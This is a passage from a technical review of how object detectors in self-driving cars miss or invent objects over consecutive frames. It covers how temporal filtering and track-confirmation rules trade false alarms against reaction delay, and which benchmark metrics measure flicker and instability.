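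Motro and Ghosh found that, on real driving recordings, modelling persistent false detections helped much more than modelling persistent misses. They used a tracking score that penalises misses, false detections and confused identities, with 100 being perfect. With a strong detector, modelling persistent false detections raised the score from 81.4 to 86.6, while modelling persistent misses raised it only from 86.4 to 86.6. They suggest that few unexpected misses remained with this detector because their tracker already handled hidden objects separately and could use weak detections.

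### Run lengths in recent detectors

Later detectors still produce long runs of errors. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compared three detection and tracking systems with human annotations of two large driving datasets. One system, BEVFusion, combines camera images with laser scans. In one recording, it failed to match a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. In another, it missed the vehicle ahead for 38 annotated frames, or 19 seconds, almost the whole recording. BEVFusion missed 40% of cars in that dataset overall. If its misses were independent, the probability of 38 in a row would be below one in a quadrillion.

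A different system reported a phantom object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 39 frames, also about 19 seconds. No vote over a practical number of frames would have removed these errors. These striking examples are not typical, and some misses may be less serious than they sound. Kaul and colleagues counted an object as missed if the system placed its centre more than two metres from the annotated position, so a car placed 2.1 metres away would count as missed.

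Kaul and colleagues also compared whole systems. On one dataset, CenterPoint produced 40,172 phantom car tracks and AB3DMOT produced 36,239. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, and when the researchers multiplied the braking each phantom would call for by its duration, AB3DMOT's total was 50% higher.

*Following the Flow* (2026) measures runs more directly, for small objects seen by event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete images. For each object, it reports the average length of an unbroken series of detections and the longest gap, both as a share of the time the object was present. Several existing detectors produced short bursts of detections with few in between. The paper's own method, which models motion over time, kept detecting objects for longer.

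Errors in successive frames are more strongly dependent in some settings than in others. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) examines errors in predicting where road users will move. A model with a low-error and a high-error state fitted three driving datasets best. In city traffic, the fitted probability of switching between states was 0.5 to 0.9 per step, so a state would last only one or two steps on average. Engineers therefore can't assume that a run length measured on one task or dataset applies to another.

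*TRIM* (2026) gives indirect evidence that extra frames soon become redundant. Its monitor is designed to flag failures of a 3D detector. The monitor ranked failures above successes better with two frames than with one, but extending the window from two frames to eight made almost no further difference. However, when the monitor had to catch 95% of failures, its false-alarm rate fell from 82.6% with one frame to 77.4% with eight.

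### How aviation engineers treat successive frames

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) follows a 2020 report on neural networks by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the Swiss company Daedalean. Written after a project that ended in 2021, it examines a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. Cima and colleagues deliberately restrict the network to single images and leave combining frames to conventional filters, which engineers understand better.

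This choice means the safety argument must cover how errors depend on one another. Filters such as the Kalman filter usually require errors that average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated over time. The errors need not follow a bell curve, but the Kalman filter is the best possible filter only if they do.

Cima and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a large error in one frame. The image may have hit an isolated weak spot of the model, where changing a single pixel would restore a good answer. The next frame is slightly different, so a large error there should be no more likely than usual. Alternatively, the aircraft may be flying in conditions that were rare in the training data or that make the task harder. The next frame then shares the problem, and errors come in sequences that violate the filter's assumptions.

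The usual performance guarantee for a network does not distinguish these cases, because it limits the average error over all conditions. Cima and colleagues therefore ask developers to check the average error separately for different operating conditions. For the aircraft detector, this could mean separate tests for distant aircraft against clouds and for dark aircraft against bright sky. These tests can reveal a weakness only in conditions that someone thought to test separately, and the weakness may occur only in a combination of conditions, such as a white aircraft over snow when the sun is low.

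### Testing independence before relying on it

The basic test for independence uses video in which each object keeps its identity from frame to frame, and compares how often a miss follows a miss with how often a miss follows a detection. If the misses are independent, the two rates should be equal apart from chance. *PEM* describes such a count for Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds each. It divides the car's surroundings into sectors of 30 degrees and rings of 10 metres, with four levels of visibility, and estimates separate transition rates for each combination. Where there are few examples, the estimate also uses data from neighbouring areas. Human annotators had marked these recordings only twice per second, so the counts cannot show how errors behave over a tenth of a second.

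Detecting strong dependence takes little data. Suppose a tester collects 100 misses, each from a separate encounter with a pedestrian, and checks the frame after each one. With a miss rate of 10%, about 10 of those frames would also be misses if errors were independent, compared with 80 under the Markov chain. Even 20 would be strong evidence against independence.

Justifying the 0.001% figure for five misses in a row takes far more data. Equal rates after one miss are not enough, because dependence might appear only after several. If the misses really are independent, only one frame in 10,000 follows four consecutive misses, so the tester needs about a million frames to observe 100 such cases. Testing the 0.001% directly is no easier. To show with 95% confidence that the true probability is no higher, the tester needs about 300,000 separate encounters, with one five-frame sequence from each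 and no run of five misses. Taking many overlapping sequences from the same approach would count the same conditions repeatedly.

The same difficulty makes it tempting to assume independence in systems that combine several sensors or models. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* argues that directly proving better-than-human driving would require an infeasible amount of labelled data. Developers therefore test the parts separately and combine the results, which works especially well if the parts' errors are independent.

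SMIRK's less ambitious five-frame requirement does not depend on the assumption. A tester can directly check that, in 99% of sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one of the five frames. About 300 separate encounters without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. The mix of encounters still matters, because a detector that failed in every foggy encounter could meet the 99% requirement if fewer than 1% of encounters were foggy.

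## Theory: the reaction delay added by smoothing, hysteresis and track confirmation

Filters that steady a detector's output usually also delay it, because they require more evidence before the output changes. The examples in this section use a 10-frame-per-second camera on a car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), so the car travels two metres during each frame of delay. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van and first appears in frame 1. An unfiltered detector could report her in that frame.

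### Moving averages and majority votes

A moving average replaces the latest score x(t) with the mean of the last n scores:

s(t) = [x(t) + x(t−1) + … + x(t−n+1)] / n.

If a detection's score jumps from 0 to h and stays there, its average over the last n frames reaches a threshold θ after nθ/h frames, rounded up. With a five-frame average and a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.9 takes three frames and a score of 0.6 takes five, so smoothing delays weak detections more than strong ones.

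A five-frame majority vote counts detections regardless of their strength and reports her in frame 3 at the earliest, two frames, or four metres, later than the unfiltered detector. If a false detection lasts five frames, the vote also keeps reporting it for two frames after it disappears.

### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing mixes each new score with the previous smoothed value:

s(t) = a·x(t) + (1−a)·s(t−1).

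The constant a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives a steadier but slower output. If the raw score jumps from 0 to h and stays there, the smoothed score in frame n is h[1 − (1−a)ⁿ]. With a = 0.2 and h = 0.9, the first four smoothed scores are 0.18, 0.32, 0.44 and 0.53, so the output passes 0.5 in frame 4. With h = 0.6, it would take nine frames, or 18 metres, to pass 0.5.

In return, this filter cuts independent noise to a third. The earlier pedestrian's score averaged 0.52 with a noise of 0.02, and the detector missed her in 16% of frames. Once the smoothed score has settled, it falls below 0.5 in only about 0.1% of frames. But after she steps out from behind the van, the smoothed score takes about 15 frames to reach 0.5, and the car travels 30 metres in that time.

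### Hysteresis

Hysteresis adds no delay when an object's first score reaches the switch-on threshold. Suppose a system switches a detection on at 0.6 and off at 0.4. If a pedestrian scores 0.9 in frame 1, the system detects her in that frame and keeps the detection when her score later dips to 0.45.

Hysteresis can turn flicker into a lasting miss for the pedestrian whose score averages 0.52. A switch-on level of 0.6 is four standard deviations above that average, so if the noise follows a bell curve and is independent between frames, her score passes it about once in 50 minutes. The output no longer flickers, but it is almost always wrong. If she had briefly scored 0.65 under a street lamp, the same system would have kept detecting her at 0.52. Its output therefore depends on earlier frames as well as the current one.

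The delay also grows if her score rises gradually. A score rising by 0.1 per second takes one second longer to reach 0.6 than 0.5, whatever the camera's frame rate, and the car covers 20 metres in that time.

Trackers often require a higher confidence score to start a track than to continue one, according to the survey *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026). This is a form of hysteresis, and it limits tracks created by false detections. In *OmniTrack++* (2025), setting the starting threshold too high delayed tracks and missed objects early in their movement, while setting it too low produced noisy, short-lived tracks. The best result came with both thresholds at about 0.5, so a gap between them is not always useful.

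### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter smooths an object's position and speed rather than its confidence score. The gain K sets how far each new measurement corrects the filter's prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

In the simplest case, the gain K equals P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. A noisy detector has a large R and therefore a small K, so the filter gives more weight to its prediction and reacts more slowly.

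A filter that assumes constant speed follows an object moving at constant speed without a lasting lag, but it lags when a car brakes or a pedestrian starts to walk. Suppose that, once its corrections have settled, the filter corrects the position by 0.4 of the difference between measurement and prediction, and the speed by 0.1 of that difference divided by the frame interval. Under steady braking, its speed estimate lags by the frame interval times (0.4/0.1 − 0.5), which is 0.35 seconds for a frame interval of 0.1 seconds. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the filter overestimates its speed by about 2 m/s.

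*MCTrack* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of estimating speed on nuScenes, a large collection of driving recordings. Dividing the change in position between two frames by the elapsed time responded fastest. Fitting a line through three positions more than halved the roughness of the estimates, but added 0.59 seconds of delay and roughly tripled the average speed error. The Kalman filter had the smallest error and was only 0.02 seconds slower than the two-frame method. The measured delay was 3.76 seconds even for the two-frame method, which is hard to take literally, so only the differences between methods are informative.

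### Track confirmation

The usual confirmation rule, called M-of-N, accepts a track once the detector has found the object in at least M of the last N frames. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the choice of M and N as a balance between explaining new detections quickly and guarding against false ones.

The strictest version requires k detections in a row. Let p be the chance of a detection in each frame, independent of the others, and let E(k) be the average number of frames until k in a row. The tracker must first collect k−1 in a row and then look at one more frame. With probability p it is finished, and otherwise it starts again from zero:

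E(k) = E(k−1) + 1 + (1−p)·E(k).

Solving this for E(k) gives E(k) = [E(k−1) + 1]/p. Starting from E(0) = 0, the result is

E(k) = (1 − pᵏ) / [pᵏ(1−p)].

The table compares three detections in a row with the more tolerant 3-of-5 rule. The distances are those the car covers while it waits.

| Chance of detection per frame | One detection | Three in a row | Three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 frames (2 m) | 3.7 frames (7 m) | 3.3 frames (7 m) |
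| 70% | 1.4 frames (3 m) | 6.4 frames (13 m) | 4.5 frames (9 m) |
| 50% | 2 frames (4 m) | 14 frames (28 m) | 7.3 frames (15 m) |
| 30% | 3.3 frames (7 m) | 51 frames (103 m) | 18 frames (37 m) |

The delay grows as detection gets worse. A daylight test of the rule requiring three detections in a row, with 90% detection, would measure a wait of 0.4 seconds. At night, with 50% detection, the same rule takes 1.4 seconds. The tolerant rule takes about as long in daylight but half as long at night. Misses often come in runs, and the waits then differ from those in the table.

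### Whether the car can still stop

A car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s needs v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead. If we ignore computing and brake-response time, the car can travel 15 metres before it must brake. That takes 0.75 seconds, enough for seven whole frames.

With 90% detection, the three-in-a-row rule fails to confirm her within seven frames in 3% of such encounters. With 50% detection, it fails in 63%, the 3-of-5 rule fails in 34%, and a system that acted on one detection would fail in less than 1%. At 50% detection, the three-in-a-row rule takes 14 frames on average to confirm her. With that delay, braking starts 12 metres from her and the car reaches her at about 52 km/h. A designer can also add a fixed wait after the system decides to brake. Uber added a one-second wait of this kind to the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

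### Published confirmation settings

Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, which documents part of an open-source driving system, lists three measurements as the default for treating a track as confident, whether the object is a pedestrian, car or truck. By default, the tracker outputs objects 10 times per second and leaves out tentative ones. Autoware Foundation's *autoware radar object tracker* also requires three measurements. If these need not be consecutive and the track survives the gaps, the average wait is 3/p frames, where p is the chance of detecting the object in each frame. At 50% detection, that is six frames.

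Some confirmation rules set a minimum time as well as a minimum number of detections. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a vehicle after at least five detections and half a second. A vehicle at 20 m/s travels 10 metres in that time. The tracker deletes a tentative track after 0.2 seconds without a detection but keeps a confirmed one for 0.5 seconds. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) requires a larger number of recent measurements to confirm a track than to keep it, which amounts to hysteresis applied to a count.

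Rules can also differ in how they treat interrupted sequences. The radar system in *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) requires three detections in four scans, so it accepts the sequence hit, miss, hit, hit but clears its record after a hit followed by two misses. MathWorks' *Introduction to Track Logic*, a software tutorial, requires three detections in five, which confirms a track that the detector finds in every other frame, while a rule requiring three in a row would never confirm it.

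Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives*, went much further and reported an object only after its track exceeded 10 frames. At 10 frames per second, this would take more than a second. They also filled gaps in tracks and averaged box positions over time. For one detector, these filters reduced their measure of short-lived tracks from 0.234 to 0.026. They acknowledge that the waiting rule causes misses, but they did not report detection accuracy with the filters on, so the improvement in steadiness can't be weighed against any loss of accuracy.

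### The trade between false alarms and delay

To compare confirmation rules fairly, a tester has to measure how long each rule takes to accept a real pedestrian and how often it accepts a false one. Suppose the detector finds a real pedestrian in 50% of frames and falsely reports one at a particular empty spot in 8% of frames, and that each frame's result is independent of the others.

A sequential test can serve as the reference for these rules. It keeps a running total W of the evidence:

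W(t) = max{0, W(t−1) + log[p₁(x)/p₀(x)]}.

Here p₁(x) is the probability of the frame's result if a pedestrian is present, and p₀(x) is its probability if the spot is empty. A detection is 0.50/0.08 = 6.25 times as likely with a pedestrian present, and a miss is 0.50/0.92 = 0.54 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.83 and −0.61, which are almost exactly in the proportion 3 to −1. The test can therefore keep a score that rises by three points for a detection and falls by one for a miss, but never below zero, and confirm the pedestrian when the score reaches a limit.

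| Rule | Average wait for a real pedestrian | Average time to a false confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 2 frames (4 m) | 1.3 seconds |
| Two in a row | 6 frames (12 m) | 17 seconds |
| Three of five | 7.3 frames (15 m) | 44 seconds |
| Three in a row | 14 frames (28 m) | 3.5 minutes |
| Four in a row | 30 frames (60 m) | 44 minutes |
| Sequential test, limit 6 | 5.3 frames (11 m) | 14 seconds |
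| Sequential test, limit 8 | 7.6 frames (15 m) | 1 minute |
| Sequential test, limit 10 | 9.7 frames (19 m) | 3.8 minutes |

The sequential test gives the shortest achievable wait for a given time to a false confirmation. Raising its limit makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the wait. The three-of-five rule comes close to the best achievable trade-off, while the three-in-a-row rule falls well short. Compared with three in a row, the test with a limit of 10 gives slightly fewer false alarms and confirms the pedestrian about four frames, or nine metres, sooner, because a single miss lowers its score by one point instead of erasing all the earlier detections.

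*Minimum Delay Object Detection from Video* (Lao and Sundaramoorthi, 2019) explains the sense in which the test's delay is the "best achievable". Among all rules with an acceptable false-alarm rate, the test has the shortest average delay when the object appears at the least favourable moment. This result requires the frames to be independent and both probabilities to be known. The paper assumes that the detector's remaining errors are independent once the object's class and path are known, but in real video, misses come in runs. The guarantee is therefore weaker on the road, and the table's times to a false confirmation would be large overestimates for a signpost that keeps resembling a pedestrian.

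They applied the test to several detectors on 21 road videos containing 917 labelled objects. It found objects sooner on average than the same detector working frame by frame, at every false-alarm rate they plotted. A single-frame detector can react immediately, but to keep false alarms equally rare it needs a high threshold, and it may wait a long time for one strong score. The sequential test can add up several weaker ones. Part of the advantage came from finding more objects, because a missed object counted as delayed for the whole time it was visible. But the test was also faster on the objects it did find.

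Two versions of one detector, SSD300 and SSD512, performed almost identically on individual frames, but SSD512 detected objects sooner with the sequential test. Lao and Sundaramoorthi attribute this to its more consistent results across frames, which let the evidence build up more quickly. *Quickest Moving Object Detection* (2016) had measured a similar trade-off for moving objects, where raising the threshold reduced false alarms but lengthened delays.

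### Adaptive confirmation

A fixed count treats a detection with a score of 0.95 like one with a score of 0.51. Benbarka, Schröder and Zell (2021) objected that a tracker has no reason to wait for more matches if the first detection is already convincing. Their tracker outputs an object as soon as its accumulated confidence passes a threshold. Earlier, *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Modal, Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) trained a small network to decide whether each unmatched detection should start a track. MathWorks describes a rule that is closer to the sequential test and changes a score after each hit or miss, according to the sensor's detection and false-alarm rates.

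Autoware's settings have changed too. A later version of the documentation for Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker* no longer lists the fixed count of three, although it still describes an option to trust a detector's own estimate that an object exists. A code change from August 2025, listed on the software-analysis site CodeScene, raised the half-life of an undetected object's existence probability from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. After one second without a detection, the probability therefore falls to 25% of its earlier value instead of 10%. This helps the tracker keep a pedestrian through a run of missed detections, but it also makes the tracker keep phantom objects for longer.

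Knowledge of the scene can help a tracker start tracks sooner without treating every detection as more credible. The tracker in *A Semantic and Occlusion-Aware GM-PHD Filter* (Menezes and Campbell, 2026) assigns a higher probability to new pedestrians appearing on pavements, at the edges of the sensor's view and beside objects that could hide someone. In each of 100 simulated trials, the version with fixed detection and survival probabilities started tracks sooner on average than a tracker that used the same probability of new pedestrians everywhere. A method that placed a possible new object at every detection was faster still in 95 trials, but its precision fell sharply as false detections became more common. On real driving recordings, the context-aware tracker matched or beat the uniform one for 72% of objects.

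*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) measured start-up delay directly. It gave several trackers the same detections of pedestrians around a mobile robot, so differences in the results came from the trackers. A start counted as successful only if the tracker then placed the pedestrian correctly, without interruption and under one identity, for one second. Within 0.2 seconds of the first detection, Fast-Poly had successfully started tracking 45.0% of pedestrians, compared with 29.4% for the researchers' own PedRefTrack, which confirms tracks more selectively. By 0.4 seconds they were almost level, at 46.8% and 46.5%. PedRefTrack had slightly higher precision (41.3% against 39.8%).

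Even after half a second, the trackers had established tracks for only 39% to 56% of pedestrians, partly because the definition of success was strict. PedRefTrack started tracks more slowly, but it kept a correct track through 37% of one-second detection gaps, compared with less than 1% for Fast-Poly.

### Tests that count latency

Waiting for confirmation comes on top of the time the computer needs to process each image. Common benchmarks record these delays only partly. *nuScenes* (2019) introduced measures of the time from the start of an object's track to its first detection and of the longest gap in detection. But both measures use time in the recording. *SPARK* (2026) points out that the benchmark's scores ignore the detector's computing time, so a slow detector can score as well as a fast one.

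*Bend the Clock* (2026) describes a stricter method, streaming average precision. At each moment, it compares the latest available output with the scene as it is then, not with the older image that produced the output. If a detector takes 0.2 seconds to process an image, a cyclist moving at 5 m/s will be a metre from the reported position when the output arrives.

*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added a delay to a network driving a simulated car. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 91% of routes. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8%, and collision rates were 83% to 100%. The delay affected every driving command, so these results do not show how long a system can safely wait to confirm one pedestrian. *DrivingBench* (2026) accounts for latency in tests where AI models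 that interpret images and text drive a real Toyota Corolla. With Astra, the model that issued commands fastest, the car typically moved about four metres between the last image the model received and the car's acceptance of its command.

*Bend the Clock* tries to offset computing time by predicting where objects will be when the output becomes available. This can correct the position of a cyclist the detector has already found, but it can't remove the delay caused by a rule that requires detections in several frames before confirming her track.

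## Benchmark experiments: flips on altered images and flicker in video

Researchers measure instability by comparing a model's outputs on slightly altered copies of a photograph or on neighbouring frames of a video. They have devised many scores for these changes in output, and the choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models. Most of the scores date from 2016 to 2022. The models first tested with them are now old, but the scores also work for newer models.

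### Altered photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-P, a benchmark built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of slight change: two types of noise, two types of blur, snow, brightness, shifting, rotation, tilt and size. In a shifting sequence, for example, the photograph moves sideways by one pixel per frame.

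Their flip probability is the share of successive frames that receive different labels:

FP = 1/[m(n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)].

Here m is the number of sequences, n is the number of frames in each, and f(xᵢ,ⱼ) is the model's top label for frame j of sequence i. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. A classifier whose label changes three times in a 31-frame sequence has a flip probability of 3/30, or 10%.

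For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean photograph instead of its neighbour, because the noisy frames have no natural order. This choice affects the result. If each noisy frame independently has a 10% chance of getting one particular wrong label and otherwise keeps the photograph's label, then on average 10% of frames differ in label from the photograph, but 18% of neighbouring pairs differ from each other (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

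Some kinds of image change cause more flips than others. To make them comparable, the benchmark divides a model's flip probability for each kind by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and then averages the results. A mean flip rate of 50% therefore means about half as many flips as AlexNet, not a flip in half of the frames. The 7.9% that Zhang measured for ResNet50 before adding blur is a flip probability that was not divided by AlexNet's.

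A tester can compute flip probability without knowing the correct labels. But a change from a wrong label to the right one counts the same as the reverse, and a classifier that labels every picture "toucan" gets a perfect score of 0%. Each sequence in ImageNet-P shows the same photograph throughout, so the benchmark never penalises a model for responding to a real change of subject. In a film, the formula would count a flip if the label changed correctly when the camera turned from a dog to a cat.

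Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested networks on heavily degraded images and found that accuracy on these is a different property from stability under slight changes. A training method designed to protect networks from deliberately harmful alterations made them substantially more stable on ImageNet-P, even though attackers had already found a way around that protection.

### Neighbouring frames from real videos

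A sliding photograph is only a substitute for what a moving camera records. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, instead chose 56,209 frames from YouTube videos and took up to five frames before and five after each one, at 15 frames per second. They trained 12 types of network to name the main object, each with and without earlier training on ImageNet, which gave 24 models. Their score is the probability that a model is right on a neighbouring frame, given that it is right on the chosen frame:

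R = P(f(neighbour) = y | f(chosen frame) = y),

where y is the correct label. If a classifier is right on 1,000 chosen frames and on 9,600 of their 10,000 neighbours, it scores 96%.

More accurate models also scored higher on this measure. Azulay and Weiss had concluded that newer networks were less stable under shifts, but Gu and colleagues object that this conclusion came from tests on shrunken photographs. They found that more accurate models were more stable under small shifts of ordinary images.

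They also examined which artificial image changes could replace video when testing stability. Across the 24 models, the correlation with stability on video was 0.97 for small shifts and 0.96 for changes in colour saturation, but only 0.65 for random noise and −0.1 for pixelation. A developer without suitable video could therefore use shifted images to estimate how stable a model would be on video, but pixelated images would be almost useless for this.

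Tests that simulate attacks are also a poor substitute for tests on video frames. They typically allow each pixel value to change by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Between video frames 66 milliseconds apart, the most-changed pixel value differed by 213 levels on average, even though the frames usually looked alike. Of the frame pairs in which a model was right on one and wrong on the other, fewer than 0.01% stayed within that limit. Gu and colleagues tried several training methods, including one designed to resist attacks, but none made all 12 types of network more stable. The largest gain they list was 1.3%.

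### The worst frame nearby

In 2021, Shankar and colleagues used a much stricter score. They chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos and took up to ten frames on either side, so each set covers about two-thirds of a second. A classifier gets credit for a set only if it is right on every frame in it:

worst-frame accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ).

N is the number of sets, and L is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The maximum covers all frames b in set i, so one mistake loses the credit for the whole set.

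Across 47 classifiers, the median drop from ordinary to worst-frame accuracy was 16 percentage points on the first of two video collections and 10 on the second. The table shows results from the first collection. Its last column divides the drop by the ordinary accuracy, which gives the approximate share of correct answers that become wrong on at least one nearby frame.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop (points) | Share of correct answers lost |
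|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 | 19% |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 | 17% |
| ResNet-50, trained on the worst nearby frames | 36.2% | 29.8% | 6.4 | 18% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 89.2% | 6.1 | 6% |

Training on the worst frames barely changed the share of correct answers the model lost. The drop shrank from 15.1 to 6.4 points mainly because the resulting model had far fewer correct answers to lose. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, was the exception. It had the highest accuracy and lost only 6% of its correct answers. Its drop on the second collection was similar, at 6.7 points.

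Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors by replacing each chosen frame with the nearby frame that gave the lowest average precision, a standard accuracy score that reflects both missed objects and false detections. The median drop was 14 points. One detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 62.8 to 48.8. Its score for the boxes alone, without labels, still fell from 76.6 to 64.2, so confusion between object types explains only part of the drop.

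Some of the drop could come from neighbouring frames that look different, for instance because the camera jerked or the object turned away. Four annotators therefore compared 71,660 pairs of frames and discarded the 19% that were dissimilar or wrongly labelled. Most of the drop remained for ResNet-152, which still lost 14.6 points instead of 16.2 on one collection and 8.2 instead of 10.0 on the other.

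Video compression could be another cause, since video files store some frames in full and reconstruct others from their neighbours. Removing the frames reconstructed from earlier ones reduced ResNet-152's drop from 14.6 to 10.2 points. Removing those reconstructed from both earlier and later frames reduced it to 12.2. Shankar and colleagues conclude that compression is not a major cause. These results can't show how much it contributes, because removing frames also gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

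### One sequence, conflicting scores

The following invented example shows how these measures can disagree. A pedestrian stays in view for ten nearly identical frames, and two classifiers label her as a pedestrian (P) or a cyclist (C). Frame 5 is the chosen frame.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in frames 1 to 10 | P P P P P P P C P P | P P P P P C C C C C |
| Accuracy over all frames | 90% | 50% |
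| Flip probability | 2/9 = 22% | 1/9 = 11% |
| Gu and colleagues' neighbour accuracy | 8/9 = 89% | 4/9 = 44% |
| Worst-frame accuracy | 0% | 0% |

B is twice as stable as A by flip probability, but A is twice as good as B by neighbour accuracy, because A makes one mistake near the chosen frame and B makes five. They are equally bad by worst-frame accuracy.

A majority vote over the latest three frames would remove A's only mistake. With B, it would correct frame 6 but report a cyclist from frame 7 onwards. The worst-frame score is therefore the same for A, which filtering makes perfect, and B, which filtering barely helps.

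The size of the published drops also depends on how many frames were searched. The median set had 20 similar frames. If ResNet-50 made independent mistakes in 1.25% of frames near a correctly labelled one, it would make at least one mistake in 22% of such sets, the share in the table. A three-frame vote would then be wrong in about 0.05% of frames, and fewer than 1% of sets would contain a mistake after voting. If the mistakes lasted for half a second, the vote would remove few of them. The worst-frame score doesn't measure how long mistakes last, so it can greatly overstate the errors of a filtered system. It is more relevant to a system that acts on individual frames.

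### Boxes that vanish, wander or change size

Detectors can be unstable even when every label is right. Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, divide this instability into three parts. Their fragment error measures how often a detector loses or regains an object:

E_F = (1/N) Σₖ fₖ/(tₖ − 1).

N is the number of objects, tₖ is the number of frames in which object k is present, and fₖ is the number of times it changes between detected and missed. An object that the detector finds in every other frame contributes 100%, while one that it always or never finds contributes 0%.

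The centre error measures how much a box wanders. In each frame, the tester divides the horizontal distance between the detected and true centres by the true width of the object, and the vertical distance by its true height:

e_x = (x_detected − x_true)/w_true and e_y = (y_detected − y_true)/h_true.

E_C is the standard deviation of e_x plus that of e_y, averaged over all objects. If the box around a 50-pixel-wide pedestrian is always five pixels too far right, e_x is 0.1 in every frame and the centre error is zero. If the box alternates between five pixels too far right and five too far left, e_x alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 and the error is 0.1.

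The scale and ratio error, E_R, applies the same idea to size and shape. It adds the standard deviations of two quantities:

√[(w_detected × h_detected)/(w_true × h_true)] and (w_detected/h_detected)/(w_true/h_true).

A box that is always 10% too large also adds no stability error. Zhang and Wang accept this deliberately because accuracy scores already penalise a constant offset. Their total stability error is E_F + E_C + E_R.

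Changes in box size matter because some driver-assistance systems estimate the time to collision from how fast an object grows in the image. Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead and the distance is closing at 10 m/s, which leaves four seconds. At ten frames per second, the car's image should grow by about 2.5% per frame. If the width of the box also jitters by 2.5%, the car may appear not to grow at all, as if no collision were coming, or to grow by 5%, as if the collision were two seconds away.

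Zhang and Wang tested two detectors on street and driving videos and found that accuracy correlated only weakly with their three stability errors. They also compared three ways to improve the detectors' output. Averaging overlapping boxes instead of keeping only the highest-scoring one improved both accuracy and stability. Copying boxes to neighbouring frames mainly improved accuracy and reduced fragment error, while averaging boxes with a tracker's estimate mainly made the boxes steadier. The best combination reduced the total stability error by 8% to 15%.

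A more accurate detector can flicker more than a less accurate one. In *Towards Robust Visual Diver Detection Onboard Autonomous Underwater Robots*, de Langis, Fulton and Sattar measured the three errors in detectors that help underwater robots follow divers. Their models included YOLOv4, released in 2020. Detectors from the SSD family generally had higher average precision than the YOLO models but more than twice their fragment error. A version of SSD with a memory of earlier frames lost divers less often than ordinary SSD detectors of comparable precision.

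The fragment error excludes detections that match no real object, so a phantom pedestrian that flickers on an empty road does not affect it. Long misses also barely affect it. Kaul and colleagues found that BEVFusion missed the vehicle ahead for 38 annotated frames in a row, but that run could add at most two status changes.

### Consistency between pairs of frames

Tung and colleagues count the same losses and recoveries but average them differently. For neighbouring frames i and j, their consistency score is

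C = (|Gᵢ ∩ Gⱼ| − |Mᵢ,ⱼ| − |Mⱼ,ᵢ|)/|Gᵢ ∩ Gⱼ|.

|Gᵢ ∩ Gⱼ| is the number of real objects present in both frames, |Mᵢ,ⱼ| is the number of these that the detector finds only in frame i, and |Mⱼ,ᵢ| is the number that it finds only in frame j. The score for a video is the average over all neighbouring pairs.

A 2022 study reported consistency scores between 83.2% and 97.1% for four detectors on 11 videos. At 30 frames per second, a score of 83.2% would mean a typical object appears or disappears about five times a second, compared with just under once a second at 97.1%. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN were more accurate and more consistent than the faster RetinaNet and SSD. This agrees with the pattern Gu and colleagues found for classifiers, but not with the results for divers, so a developer can't rely on accuracy to predict stability.

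Averaging over frames instead of objects can change the result a lot. For example, suppose a detector finds one pedestrian in all 101 frames of a video. A second pedestrian is present only in the first 11 frames, and the detector finds her in every second one. Her fragment error is 100% and the other pedestrian's is 0%, so the average over objects is 50%. Consistency, however, is 50% for the first ten pairs of frames and 100% for the other 90, so the average over pairs is 95%. The score for each object is more useful to a tester who cares about people who appear briefly, such as a child who runs across the road.

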